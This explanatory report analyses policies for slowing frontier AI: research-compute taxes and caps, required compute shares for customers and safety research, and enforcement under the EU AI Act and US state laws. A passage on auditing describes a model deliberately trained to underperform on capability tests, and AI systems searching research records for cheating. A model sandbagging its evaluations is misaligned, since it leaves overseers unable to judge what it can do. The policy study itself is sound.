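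The larger allowance could be very valuable. Suppose an approved safety case raises the cap from 30 units to 36, and each extra unit of research is worth $3 billion to the developer but costs it $2 billion. The six extra units are then worth a net $6 billion a year, which gives the developer an equally strong incentive to invest in safety work and in persuading the reviewers. The provision is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. Calero favours general limits partly because experts disagree about what would make a powerful system safe enough, but a regulator has to take a side in that disagreement to approve a safety case.

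The cap on single runs prevents a developer from putting most of its yearly allowance into one model. It also takes effect immediately, whereas limits on research slow progress only over the medium to long term. A huge run would be harder to disguise than thousands of small experiments. The cap probably slows the discovery of new methods as well, since some of them work only at large scale. For example, Calero thinks nobody could have made reasoning models work at the size of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, however much they spent on research.

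### How developers divide their compute

Experiments produce most of the methods that let developers reach a given capability with fewer operations. A limit on final training runs, which produce the released models, does not restrict those experiments. Calero estimates that final runs use about a tenth of research compute. If he is right, a tax that doubled the cost of final runs would add only about 10% to a developer's research compute bill.

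That tenth comes from an Epoch AI estimate that covers only OpenAI in 2024. Journalists saw documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, which put the year's compute costs at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The last figure was only part of what OpenAI spent on research compute, because the accounts spread that cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which doubled the research figure to $2 billion and brought the total for training and research to $5 billion. It then estimated that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost just under $500 million in total.

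The result depends heavily on these assumptions. Final runs would be 8% of the total if the accounts had spread the cost over three years, and 12% if they had not spread it at all. The investor documents also relied on a forecast for the last quarter. For GPT-4.5, the most expensive model, Epoch AI assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges imply a cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, although the true cost is unlikely to be at either extreme. In a separate article, Epoch AI called the reported research figures quite uncertain.

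Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since provided better evidence, because they had to disclose their spending to list on the Hong Kong stock exchange. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those disclosures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. Final runs made up 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the cost of one video model, which could be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Both companies also spent far less on research compute than OpenAI, at $141 million and $216 million.

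Denain and Wu measured spending in dollars, while Calero proposes a tax on operations. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail and machines sit idle. If final runs take 10% of the money and complete 30% of the operations their chips could perform, while other research completes 15%, final runs account for 18% of all operations. A tax on operations would therefore fall more heavily on final runs than the spending figures suggest.

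Newer figures show how developers divide their compute between research and customers.

| Developer and period | Share for research and training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 74% | Press reports of investor documents |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | Epoch AI's reading of reported figures |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% | Press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66%, including other internal use | Estimate from its stock-market filing |

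The figure for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and Epoch AI also compiled the reports on Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI's leaked accounts show a larger share of spending going to research. According to Jacobs's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, the company spent $19.2 billion on research and development that year and $7.5 billion on serving customers. However, the research figure includes salaries, and the customer figure may leave out the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free.

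The most recent numbers are in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers and at most $640 million for free access. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it divides them, so the filing doesn't show what share went to final training runs.

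AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will devote 20% of its compute to training runs, 20% to outside customers, 35% to experiments, 20% to generating training data, and the rest to running AI systems that do research. Training runs would then use about a quarter of the compute not used for customers. Calero's reason for taxing research as a whole would still hold at that share, because a tax on final runs alone would miss the other three quarters. A regulator would need a better estimate of the share to make the two caps consistent. Under a yearly cap of 30 units, a developer that uses a tenth of its compute for final runs would use 3 units on them, while one that uses a quarter would use 7.5.

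A tax authority would also have to decide what counts as research. Calero would count any compute a developer controls whose results benefit its research, including failed runs and the generation of training data. That would cover an AI agent that writes code for experiments but not one that prepares invoices, though both may run on the same chips in the same hour. A list of chip owners wouldn't show the authority who owed the tax, because some developers mostly use chips that belong to cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

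### Overhang and the case for a long slowdown

While a government forbids training runs above a certain size, engineers keep designing faster chips and researchers keep improving their methods. The gap between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build is called an overhang. When the restriction ends, developers quickly close part of the gap, so for a while progress is faster than it would have been without the restriction.

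Suppose that each year chips perform 1.4 times as many operations per dollar and better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third. A fixed budget then buys 4.2 times as much effective computation each year. After a six-month pause, developers could train a model with about twice the effective computation for the same money. After a two-year pause, they could use almost 18 times as much.

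Calero therefore judges a slowdown by how much time it adds in what he calls the critical window, the range of capabilities just short of the dangerous ones. Time is most useful there because safety researchers can do their best work when the systems they study resemble the ones they worry about and the AI itself can help them. In an invented example, capability normally grows by 10 points a year, and the critical window is 10 points wide.

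| Policy | Progress inside the window | Time inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 10 points a year | 12 months |
| Six-month pause that ends long before the window | 10 points a year | 12 months |
| Six-month pause that ends just before the window | 15 points a year, while developers catch up | 8 months |
| Slowdown that lasts through the window | 4 points a year | 30 months |

After GPT-4 appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Calero's main objection is that an early pause delays everything by up to six months without adding time in the window. He also opposes a ban on new data centres because it would affect customers as much as research and would hold back specialised scientific systems such as AlphaFold.

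He accepts that a pause could be right in some circumstances. If harm arrives all at once, comes without warning, or takes many years to prepare for, a gradual approach could take developers past the danger point. Nobody knows exactly when the window begins or ends. A government that slows development too early wastes time when little useful work is possible. Staying in the window longer gives thieves more time to steal a model and other developers more time to copy it.

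A slowdown also builds up an overhang, but a smaller one. If the rules let effective computation double each year while the potential grows 4.2-fold, the gap after two years is a factor of 4.4. Even if the government never lifts the restriction, a larger gap makes forbidden models more tempting and cheaper to build, so more companies and countries can afford to break the rules. Limiting research compute helps more here than limiting training runs, because it slows the improvement in methods that creates much of the overhang.

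A long slowdown might also weaken hardware progress, because chipmakers learn by producing in volume and would learn less during years of lower demand. Calero calls this overhang decay and is not confident about it. The contracts in Anthropic's filing are a reason for doubt. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. It also has more customer demand than it can serve. If a research cap freed some of its chips, it could rent them to customers the same day, and orders for new chips might hardly fall.

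Somebody would have to decide when to start the tax and how much it should slow AI research. To spot a self-improvement loop in that research, Calero would track how much AI speeds up researchers' work, what share of compute developers use internally and how fast test scores rise. A committee might react too slowly, so he suggests automatic triggers or a schedule fixed in advance that officials can override. He sees a case for starting early with a weak version, which voters would accept more easily. He also sees a case for waiting, since a government with the power to slow AI may use it when another measure would work better.

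### What would weaken the limits

Limits on each company hold back only the companies that reach them. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and SpaceXAI about 615,000. A cap at OpenAI's level would have let SpaceXAI nearly triple its use. Methods also spread between companies through publications and rumours, so followers could catch up faster than the leaders advanced. The government might soon face five developers at the frontier instead of one or two, all with about the same capabilities and under too much competitive pressure to be cautious. Calero acknowledges that this would make some risks worse and that slowing the whole field might require a cap on the field. Such a cap would have to cover far more than the leading developers, because most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, according to Epoch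 AI.

Progressive rates partly address the objection about pioneers, because developers that push the frontier usually use the most research compute and would pay the highest rates. But a follower that used as much research compute two years later would pay just as much, unless the government had raised the thresholds by then.

Companies could also reduce what they owe under progressive rates by splitting up. Under the invented schedule, a developer with 20 units owes $11.6 billion. If it became four companies with 5 units each, they would owe a total of $2.4 billion, and their combined cap would be 120 units instead of 30. Officials could count related companies' units together, but they would have to define "related". Google, for example, owns shares in Anthropic and supplies it with chips while running a rival laboratory. Treating the two as one company would make little sense, but a developer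 could create a new firm and set up the same arrangement with it.

The tax would also restrain developers less as their budgets grew. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the larger developer's demand for research compute quadruples every year, three months of growth would offset the 29% cut. To keep that developer's research compute constant at an elasticity of −0.5, the government would have to multiply the price of compute, including tax, by 16 every year.

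The richest developers could pay the tax for some time. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the company's cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion in June 2026, so a bill of $11.6 billion would take roughly 9% of its reserves. He reads the filing as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI, and that it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Such a company would cut a lot of other spending before it cut research.

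Calero sees the erosion as partly useful, because a tax that gradually weakens allows some progress and keeps the overhang smaller. But he admits that the developers willing to pay the most may be doing the riskiest work, especially if they are close to automating their own research. In that case, the tax would stop the safer experiments first. Because of these weaknesses, the cap is the more important part of his design for frontier risk, and the tax mainly serves to slow developers before they reach the cap.

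### A tax on deployment that rises with capability

To address job losses, Calero proposes a separate tax on AI use, with a rate that rises with the model's capability. A flat token tax would also raise the cost of weaker models that mostly help people do their jobs. Under Calero's tax, a company might pay no tax on a model that drafts emails and 40% on one that can run an accounts department unaided (the rate is invented).

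The case for the tax depends on more capable models replacing workers while less capable ones assist them. Calero thinks this is plausible but unproven, and he would test it against employment data. If job losses rose with the amount of AI use rather than with model capability, he would switch to a flat rate. If they didn't appear even with very capable models, the tax would be unnecessary.

Officials would also need a way to rank models. Operations per answer are a poor guide, because a small model that works on a problem for an hour can use more operations than a large one that answers immediately. Test scores are a closer measure of capability, but a developer could tune a model to score just below the next tax band.

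As with a token tax, open-weight models limit how high the rate can go. Suppose a company can do a job for $10 with a leading closed model or for $8 with an open-weight model on its own servers, and the closed model's better work is worth an extra $5. The company gains $3 by choosing the closed model, so a tax of more than 30% makes it switch. If the open-weight model improves until the difference in quality is worth only $3, a tax of just over 10% is enough.

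That improvement may not take long. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that, on cybersecurity tasks, the best open-weight model matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If the delay is similar for office work, the tax could restrain a new, job-replacing level of capability for about half a year. After that, companies could get the same work from open-weight models without paying the tax. Calero accepts that taxes are poorly suited to preventing the job losses that would follow.

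## Required shares of compute for customers and safety research

A developer rich enough to pay Calero's research tax could continue at full speed until it reached his cap. The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the AI 2027 scenario, would control how developers divide their compute instead of what they pay for it. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that frontier developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Unlike the grid charges and revenue taxes, this rule is designed to slow frontier AI directly, and it is untested.

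### The letter behind the proposal

The group worked out its ideas in about a week in August 2026, in response to an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter was released on 28 July, and by the next day more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing that growth.

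Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories were not yet asking anyone to slow down. They turned to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to less cautious rivals. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape its language.

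According to a count relayed by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the signatories made up 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind, though many were senior. The letter names no specific measure, so people who disagree about what to do could all sign it.

### From a mild rule to a pause

A government could set minimum shares at almost any strength. The table applies five settings to a developer that now spends 60% of its compute on capabilities, 35% on customers and 5% on safety. Anthropic's split in 2025 was probably similar, with about 60% for research and training. The first row is a pilot that the AI Futures Project recommends, the middle two are invented, and the last two are the project's main proposals.

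| Setting | Minimum for customers | Minimum for published safety research | Most that can go to capabilities | Cut in capabilities compute | Time for growth to undo the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | None | 5% | 95% | None | – |
| Mild | 40% | 10% | 50% | 17% | 2 months |
| Medium | 55% | 20% | 25% | 58% | 8 months |
| Proposed shares | 70% | 25% | 5% | 92% | 22 months |
| Pause | 100% | None | None | 100% | Never |

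At the proposed shares, the developer's compute for capabilities falls from 60 units in every 100 to 5, a cut of about 92%. The developer can still sell everything it runs for customers.

The last column assumes that the developer's total compute quadruples every year, the rate at which Epoch AI finds Anthropic's compute spending is growing. The rule limits the share of compute used for capabilities, so the amount can still grow with the total. After 22 months the total would be 12 times as large, and 5% of it would equal 60% of today's total, which is what the developer uses for capabilities now. That would be a twelfth of what it could have used without the rule. A government that wanted to hold the amount down would have to keep raising the minimums or add a cap like Calero's.

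A 100% customer share amounts to a pause, because any chips that customers don't use must sit idle. The AI Futures Project treats this as a stopgap that a government could impose with little preparation. Companies could weaken it by generating and storing training data before it began. Their engineers could also keep finding ways to run existing models with less compute.

### What the remaining 5% costs

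The rule also indirectly raises the price of capabilities research. A developer that wants one more unit of compute for capabilities must add 14 units for customers and 5 for safety. If customers cover the cost of their 14 units, the developer pays for six units to use one for capabilities. The highest rate in the previous section's invented tax schedule only doubled the price of research compute.

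The customer requirement gives developers a reason to sell cheaply. If a developer can fill its customer share only by selling at 10% below cost, each extra unit of compute for capabilities costs it as much as 7.4 units instead of 6, which it may accept. The proposal does not specify whether free users count as customers. If they do, a developer could meet its 70% customer share by giving answers away.

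The developer in the example might not earn much more revenue, even though it would serve customers with twice as much compute. Anthropic has unmet demand, so it could probably sell some of the extra compute at current prices. But if every developer doubled its supply and demand had the first section's illustrative elasticity of −0.5, prices would have to fall by three-quarters to sell it all, and revenue would halve. Cheaper AI would also reach workplaces sooner, so a government worried about job losses might want Calero's deployment tax alongside the required shares.

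### How the government would check

The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with whistleblowers, legal protection for them and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce the customer share. But it would prefer auditors inside each company, with access like that of a privileged employee. The auditors would check that the compute a company reports as customer use really served customers.

Companies also could not train on customer data or any other data they retained from serving customers, and they could not buy data that AI had generated elsewhere. Without the ban on buying data, a developer could pass off the generation of training data as customer use. It could pay an outside firm to run the developer's model on a million programming problems, keep the correct solutions and sell them back as training data.

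The AI Futures Project would have auditors mostly check whether a company had published the work it did with the safety share, not decide whether that work counts as safety research. That decision would be hard because research that makes a model more reliable often also makes it more useful, and a company knows far more about its projects than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project reasons that a company would gain little from using this compute for capabilities research, because it would pay the whole cost and its rivals would share the results.

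That argument is weaker than it looks, because a company has to use a quarter of its compute for published work in any case. A capabilities project therefore takes no extra compute, and the company gives up only the safety project it could have run instead. It might well choose research that improves everyone's models if it expects the whole market to grow.

The proposal partly allows for this by starting the safety share at around 5%, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. The government would raise the share towards 25% only if the arrangement was producing safety research without advancing capabilities too much. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

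Finally, the government would measure how capable the newest models were, including those a company had not released, and adjust the shares in response. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. A company could train a model to do badly on the tests, but the AI Futures Project expects auditors to catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks and having other AI systems search the company's research records for signs of cheating.

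In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, however, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reported that OpenAI proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, in November 2026. OpenAI's figures covered pretraining, the first stage of training, so they would miss improvements that developers make afterwards.

### Why customer use and research are hard to separate

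An auditor watching only the chips may be unable to tell whether a model is running for a customer or for the developer's own research, because the computation can be the same. Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* distinguishes inference that improves answers for outside users from inference that forms part of a training programme inside the laboratory. For example, if a model solves a mathematics problem, sending the solution to a student is customer use, while saving it to train the next model is research.

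A developer can also benefit from its model's output when the customer is an outside firm. The firm might use the model to do AI research and publish what it learns, and the developer could read the results without buying any data. Much new text on the web also comes from AI models, so a developer that trains on web pages gets some AI output for free.

Auditors would also need a unit for measuring compute, which the proposal doesn't specify. If they counted chip-hours, a developer could serve customers on old chips and keep the newest for itself. If the newest chips were three times as fast as the old ones, a developer that kept 5% of the chip-hours would get nearly 14% of the operations.

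Auditors need access to company systems, and perhaps to customers' conversations, to trace where the answers go. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that monitoring network traffic could threaten users' privacy. It suggests letting AI systems do some of the auditing, since a company can wipe their memories afterwards.

Companies have so far been reluctant to give outsiders that much access. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Amodei promised independent evaluators badges, laptops and "employee-like access", and that Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that by December the companies were letting evaluators in but withholding some of the promised access, partly to protect their intellectual property. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project post had warned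 that a company could narrow voluntary access as soon as an audit threatened to restrict its training. Another replied that bank examiners avoid this problem because they have a legal right of entry.

### How much time the authors expect to gain

The only projection for these shares comes from the AI Futures Project, which proposed them. It used its own forecasting model and assumed that the 70% and 25% minimums begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls Automated Coder. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. In the projection, the other 5% of compute goes to capabilities, and the published safety research helps capabilities as much as another 5% would. For the example developer, that makes the effective cut in capabilities compute 83% instead of 92%.

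Under these assumptions, the group projects much more time between Automated Coder and far more powerful systems. Most of the added time comes early in that period. Starting the rule sooner would also delay Automated Coder, but would add less time after it. These results depend on the model's estimates of how much compute and AI assistance speed up research, which nobody has been able to measure well.

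*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) provides an independent model for a rough comparison. In it, the length of task that AI can complete grows half as fast when compute grows half as fast. The proposed shares would cut compute once without changing its growth rate. In this simple model, they would delay progress by about 22 months, the time growth takes to undo the cut, or 16 months if safety research helps capabilities by the assumed amount. This estimate leaves out AI speeding up its own development, which is the AI Futures Project's main concern.

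### Time gained too early

The AI Futures Project itself raises the most serious objection, which is that most of the extra time gained from fixed shares comes while models are still relatively weak, when the group, like Calero, thinks time is worth less. Raising the minimums as capabilities grow would help only a little, because a developer that is down to 5% has little left to cut.

The group's alternative would let developers use a model to help with AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Progress would be faster than under fixed shares while models were weak and slower once they were strong. One reader objected that it would be hard to say when training ends, and that developers would build up capabilities without learning how the new models behave in real use.

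Amodei has proposed a much shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this wholly inadequate and imagines six more generations of models before AI becomes extremely powerful. If each generation had to wait for the one before, a 14-day wait would add at most 84 days. A 90-day wait would add about a year and a half, and a nine-month wait would add four and a half years.

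In the long run, the AI Futures Project would prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1% a month. A company could then move faster when it had good evidence of safety. It would also have a reason to withdraw a misbehaving model, which it doesn't have under fixed shares. But assessors would be guessing at the probability of something that has never happened. They would also have more room for bias than auditors who count compute, and a hostile government could pressure them to punish a company it disliked.

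### Less useful research and competition from China

Publication could also make the safety research worse. A company that must publish its code will avoid using its best models and methods in the experiments, so researchers may study systems unlike the ones they worry about. The AI Futures Project would let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's design, and let them ask auditors for further exceptions. But each exception makes it easier to hide capabilities research.

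Chinese companies could read the published work too. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead at roughly four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped altogether, because Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models and methods. It therefore expects that a slowdown by the US alone could provide about a year at most, after which the government could lower the required shares to stay ahead. The group also argues that companies could use the time to secure their models, since racing ahead gains little if China can steal them.

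This reply depends on the government noticing in time that the lead is disappearing. The government would also have to reverse a policy that companies had reorganised around, and a developer that had committed most of its chips to customers under long contracts could not quickly move them back to research. The estimate of a year is a judgement by people who favour the policy, and if the true figure were four months, the required shares would have little time to work.

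### Whether US law allows it

The AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require such a slowdown with little preparation. A commenter on the post disputes this because no existing statute mentions compute shares or training runs. The president would probably have to rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act or the Defense Production Act.

According to the reader, the Supreme Court weakened the first option when it ruled 6–3, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, that the emergency-powers act does not authorise peacetime tariffs. The second act lets the government allocate production, but the reader describes it as a wartime tool for getting factories to make more. An order that made data centres produce less would use it for the opposite purpose. That objection applies more to a pause than to the proposed shares, which would move computing from research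 to customers without changing the total. Even so, the government would have to explain how serving more customers helps national defence. These are one reader's arguments, and they don't settle how a court would treat an order about compute.

A new law would be safer but slow. The reader estimates four to six years from the first draft to an enforceable rule, including 12 to 24 months for an agency to consult and write the details. Congress took about eight months to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley accounting law after Enron collapsed. Another reader replied that Congress has passed emergency bills within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. An incident worse than the July attack on Hugging Face could lead Congress to act as quickly, though a law written in days would probably leave out the auditing details that the required shares depend on.

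The government has already restricted AI models without a new law. According to Nolan, Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of one of its models. Restricting release could make the problem worse, because chips that can't serve customers become available for research.

Companies could instead agree on shares among themselves, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown may count under US antitrust law as an agreement between competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. A legal requirement would largely avoid this risk because each company would be following a government order rather than a deal with its rivals.

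### The Institute for Progress's conditional approach

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, answered the same letter in August 2026 with a more cautious plan. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. It would then encourage only the companies that crossed a threshold to move compute and staff away from that research, towards either customers and new applications or safety.

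The Institute for Progress's proposal would direct compute to much the same uses as the AI Futures Project's shares. But it relies on incentives and sets no percentages, and the institute expects that AI could still improve much faster than it does now. The institute is unsure whether a slowdown would be worthwhile, partly because it found mixed evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's tests suggested a faster trend, while Epoch AI's showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026.

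For now it recommends 23 preparatory steps, which Fist, Khan and colleagues summarise in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They chose steps that would cost little or still be useful if the risks turned out to be small. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, at least $84 million a year. Companies would report more about how far they had automated their research, and the government would tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment to extend the US lead over China.

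Several of the steps would also help to enforce compute shares. The center would lead a consortium with industry to develop ways of verifying what chips are doing, and the consortium would coordinate the construction of one data center where inspectors could verify all the computing. Auditors could use it to test whether they can tell customer use from research before a government makes any company's compute budget depend on that distinction.

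## Escalating fines for AI developers in the European Union and US states

A rule that developers must give customers 70% of their compute works only if breaking it costs them more than obeying it. No government has adopted such a rule, but the European Union and three US states have passed laws that fine developers for breaching safety and transparency duties. These laws do not limit how much compute a developer uses. However, enforcing a compute cap or a required customer share would probably take similar penalties, so the weaknesses of these fines matter for proposals to slow frontier AI.

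### The enforcement ladder

Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, set out the best-known theory of escalating penalties in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). A regulator begins with persuasion, explaining the rule and asking the firm to correct the violation. If the firm refuses, the regulator moves to warnings, then fines, and can eventually revoke the firm's licence. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because they expect most cases to end at the bottom.

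They argue that firms obey for different reasons. Some managers want to follow the law, and a regulator that fines them for an honest mistake teaches them to hide the next one. Others comply only when it is profitable, and will exploit a regulator that only persuades. Since the regulator often can't tell them apart in advance, it starts gently, escalates if the firm doesn't respond, and eases off if the firm improves. The harshest penalty works mainly as a threat, provided firms believe the regulator would use it.

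This approach suits breaches that recur and do limited damage each time, such as late paperwork. It works less well for frontier AI if a single release could do irreversible harm, because the regulator may still be trying persuasion when the harm occurs. Developers also release new models every few months, so if a case takes two years to reach a serious penalty, the model may no longer be in use.

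### The EU's steps for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act sets two levels of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and many other products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risks. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists loss of control, cyber offence and chemical or biological incidents among these risks. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office.

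| Step | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a deadline, with a warning about fines |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, if the information is insufficient or a systemic risk needs investigation |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | Ask the provider to meet its duties or reduce a systemic risk |
| Market measures (Article 93) | Ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
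| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with a provider before requesting a measure. The provider can then offer commitments to address a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission can demand steps to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 does not set that condition for withdrawing a model, which the Commission can request where necessary and appropriate. A recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* lets the AI Office bring in independent experts to evaluate models and gives providers procedural rights.

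The European Commission doesn't have to apply its enforcement measures in order of severity. According to its *Article 101*, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, mishandles a request for information or fails to comply with other requests. The maximum fine is the same in each case and does not rise for a second offence, so the Commission escalates by choosing a stricter type of measure or a larger fine within that limit. If a provider refused to withdraw a model, the main sanction in these articles would be another fine.

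The €15 million figure applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €50 million in turnover could be fined 30% of that, ten times the share a large company risks. The law firm Freshfields reads the 3% as applying to the whole corporate group. On that reading, an AI laboratory that earns €1 billion inside a group that earns €300 billion faces a maximum fine of €9 billion instead of €30 million.

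### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

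One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. A second set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor taken part in informal compliance talks. This sequence fits Ayres and Braithwaite's model, in which regulators turn to formal measures when companies don't respond to informal ones.

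Public reports up to early December 2026 mention no fine on a model provider and no order to restrict or withdraw a model. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission won't use these powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes a Commission official who said the AI Office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. In the same article, Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI warned that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. SaferAI and other groups had asked the Commission to use its powers early.

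Fining American developers also strains relations with the US government, as European taxes on digital services did. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Developers know that the Commission has to weigh each fine against the risk of a trade dispute.

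The AI Office has opened reporting channels that may help it find breaches. Engineers and contractors can report a provider anonymously, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about its developer. The general public's complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model providers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

### Penalties in California, New York and Illinois

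California's SB 53, which Goodwin (2025) describes as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, has been in force since January 2026. New York and Illinois have followed its design closely. All three laws place their main duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The state attorney general can sue a developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report a serious safety incident or departs from its framework.

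| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
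| Missing disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |

The terms come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), an amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins confirms the penalties in the Illinois law. Governor JB Pritzker signed that law on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

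Lawmakers in California and New York first considered much larger penalties. California lawmakers cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. New York's original act allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that on 27 March 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that reduced these penalties. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the amendment reduced the maximum first penalty from 2% of that revenue to 0.2%. Even the original $10 million was only 0.05% of annual revenue for a developer with $20 billion.

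The maximum fine depends on how courts count violations, which the statutes do not explain. If a developer departs from its framework for 30 days, a New York court could fine it up to $1 million by counting one violation, or up to $88 million by counting each day separately.

None of the three statutes includes a power to withdraw a model, although an attorney general might seek a court order under other laws. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which gives details such as the company's owners and contacts. But a developer that ignored this requirement for a year would owe a $365,000 penalty plus any unpaid fees.

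An early dispute in California shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing state law. Because developers write their own frameworks under SB 53, they have a reason to make vague promises, which are harder to break than precise ones.

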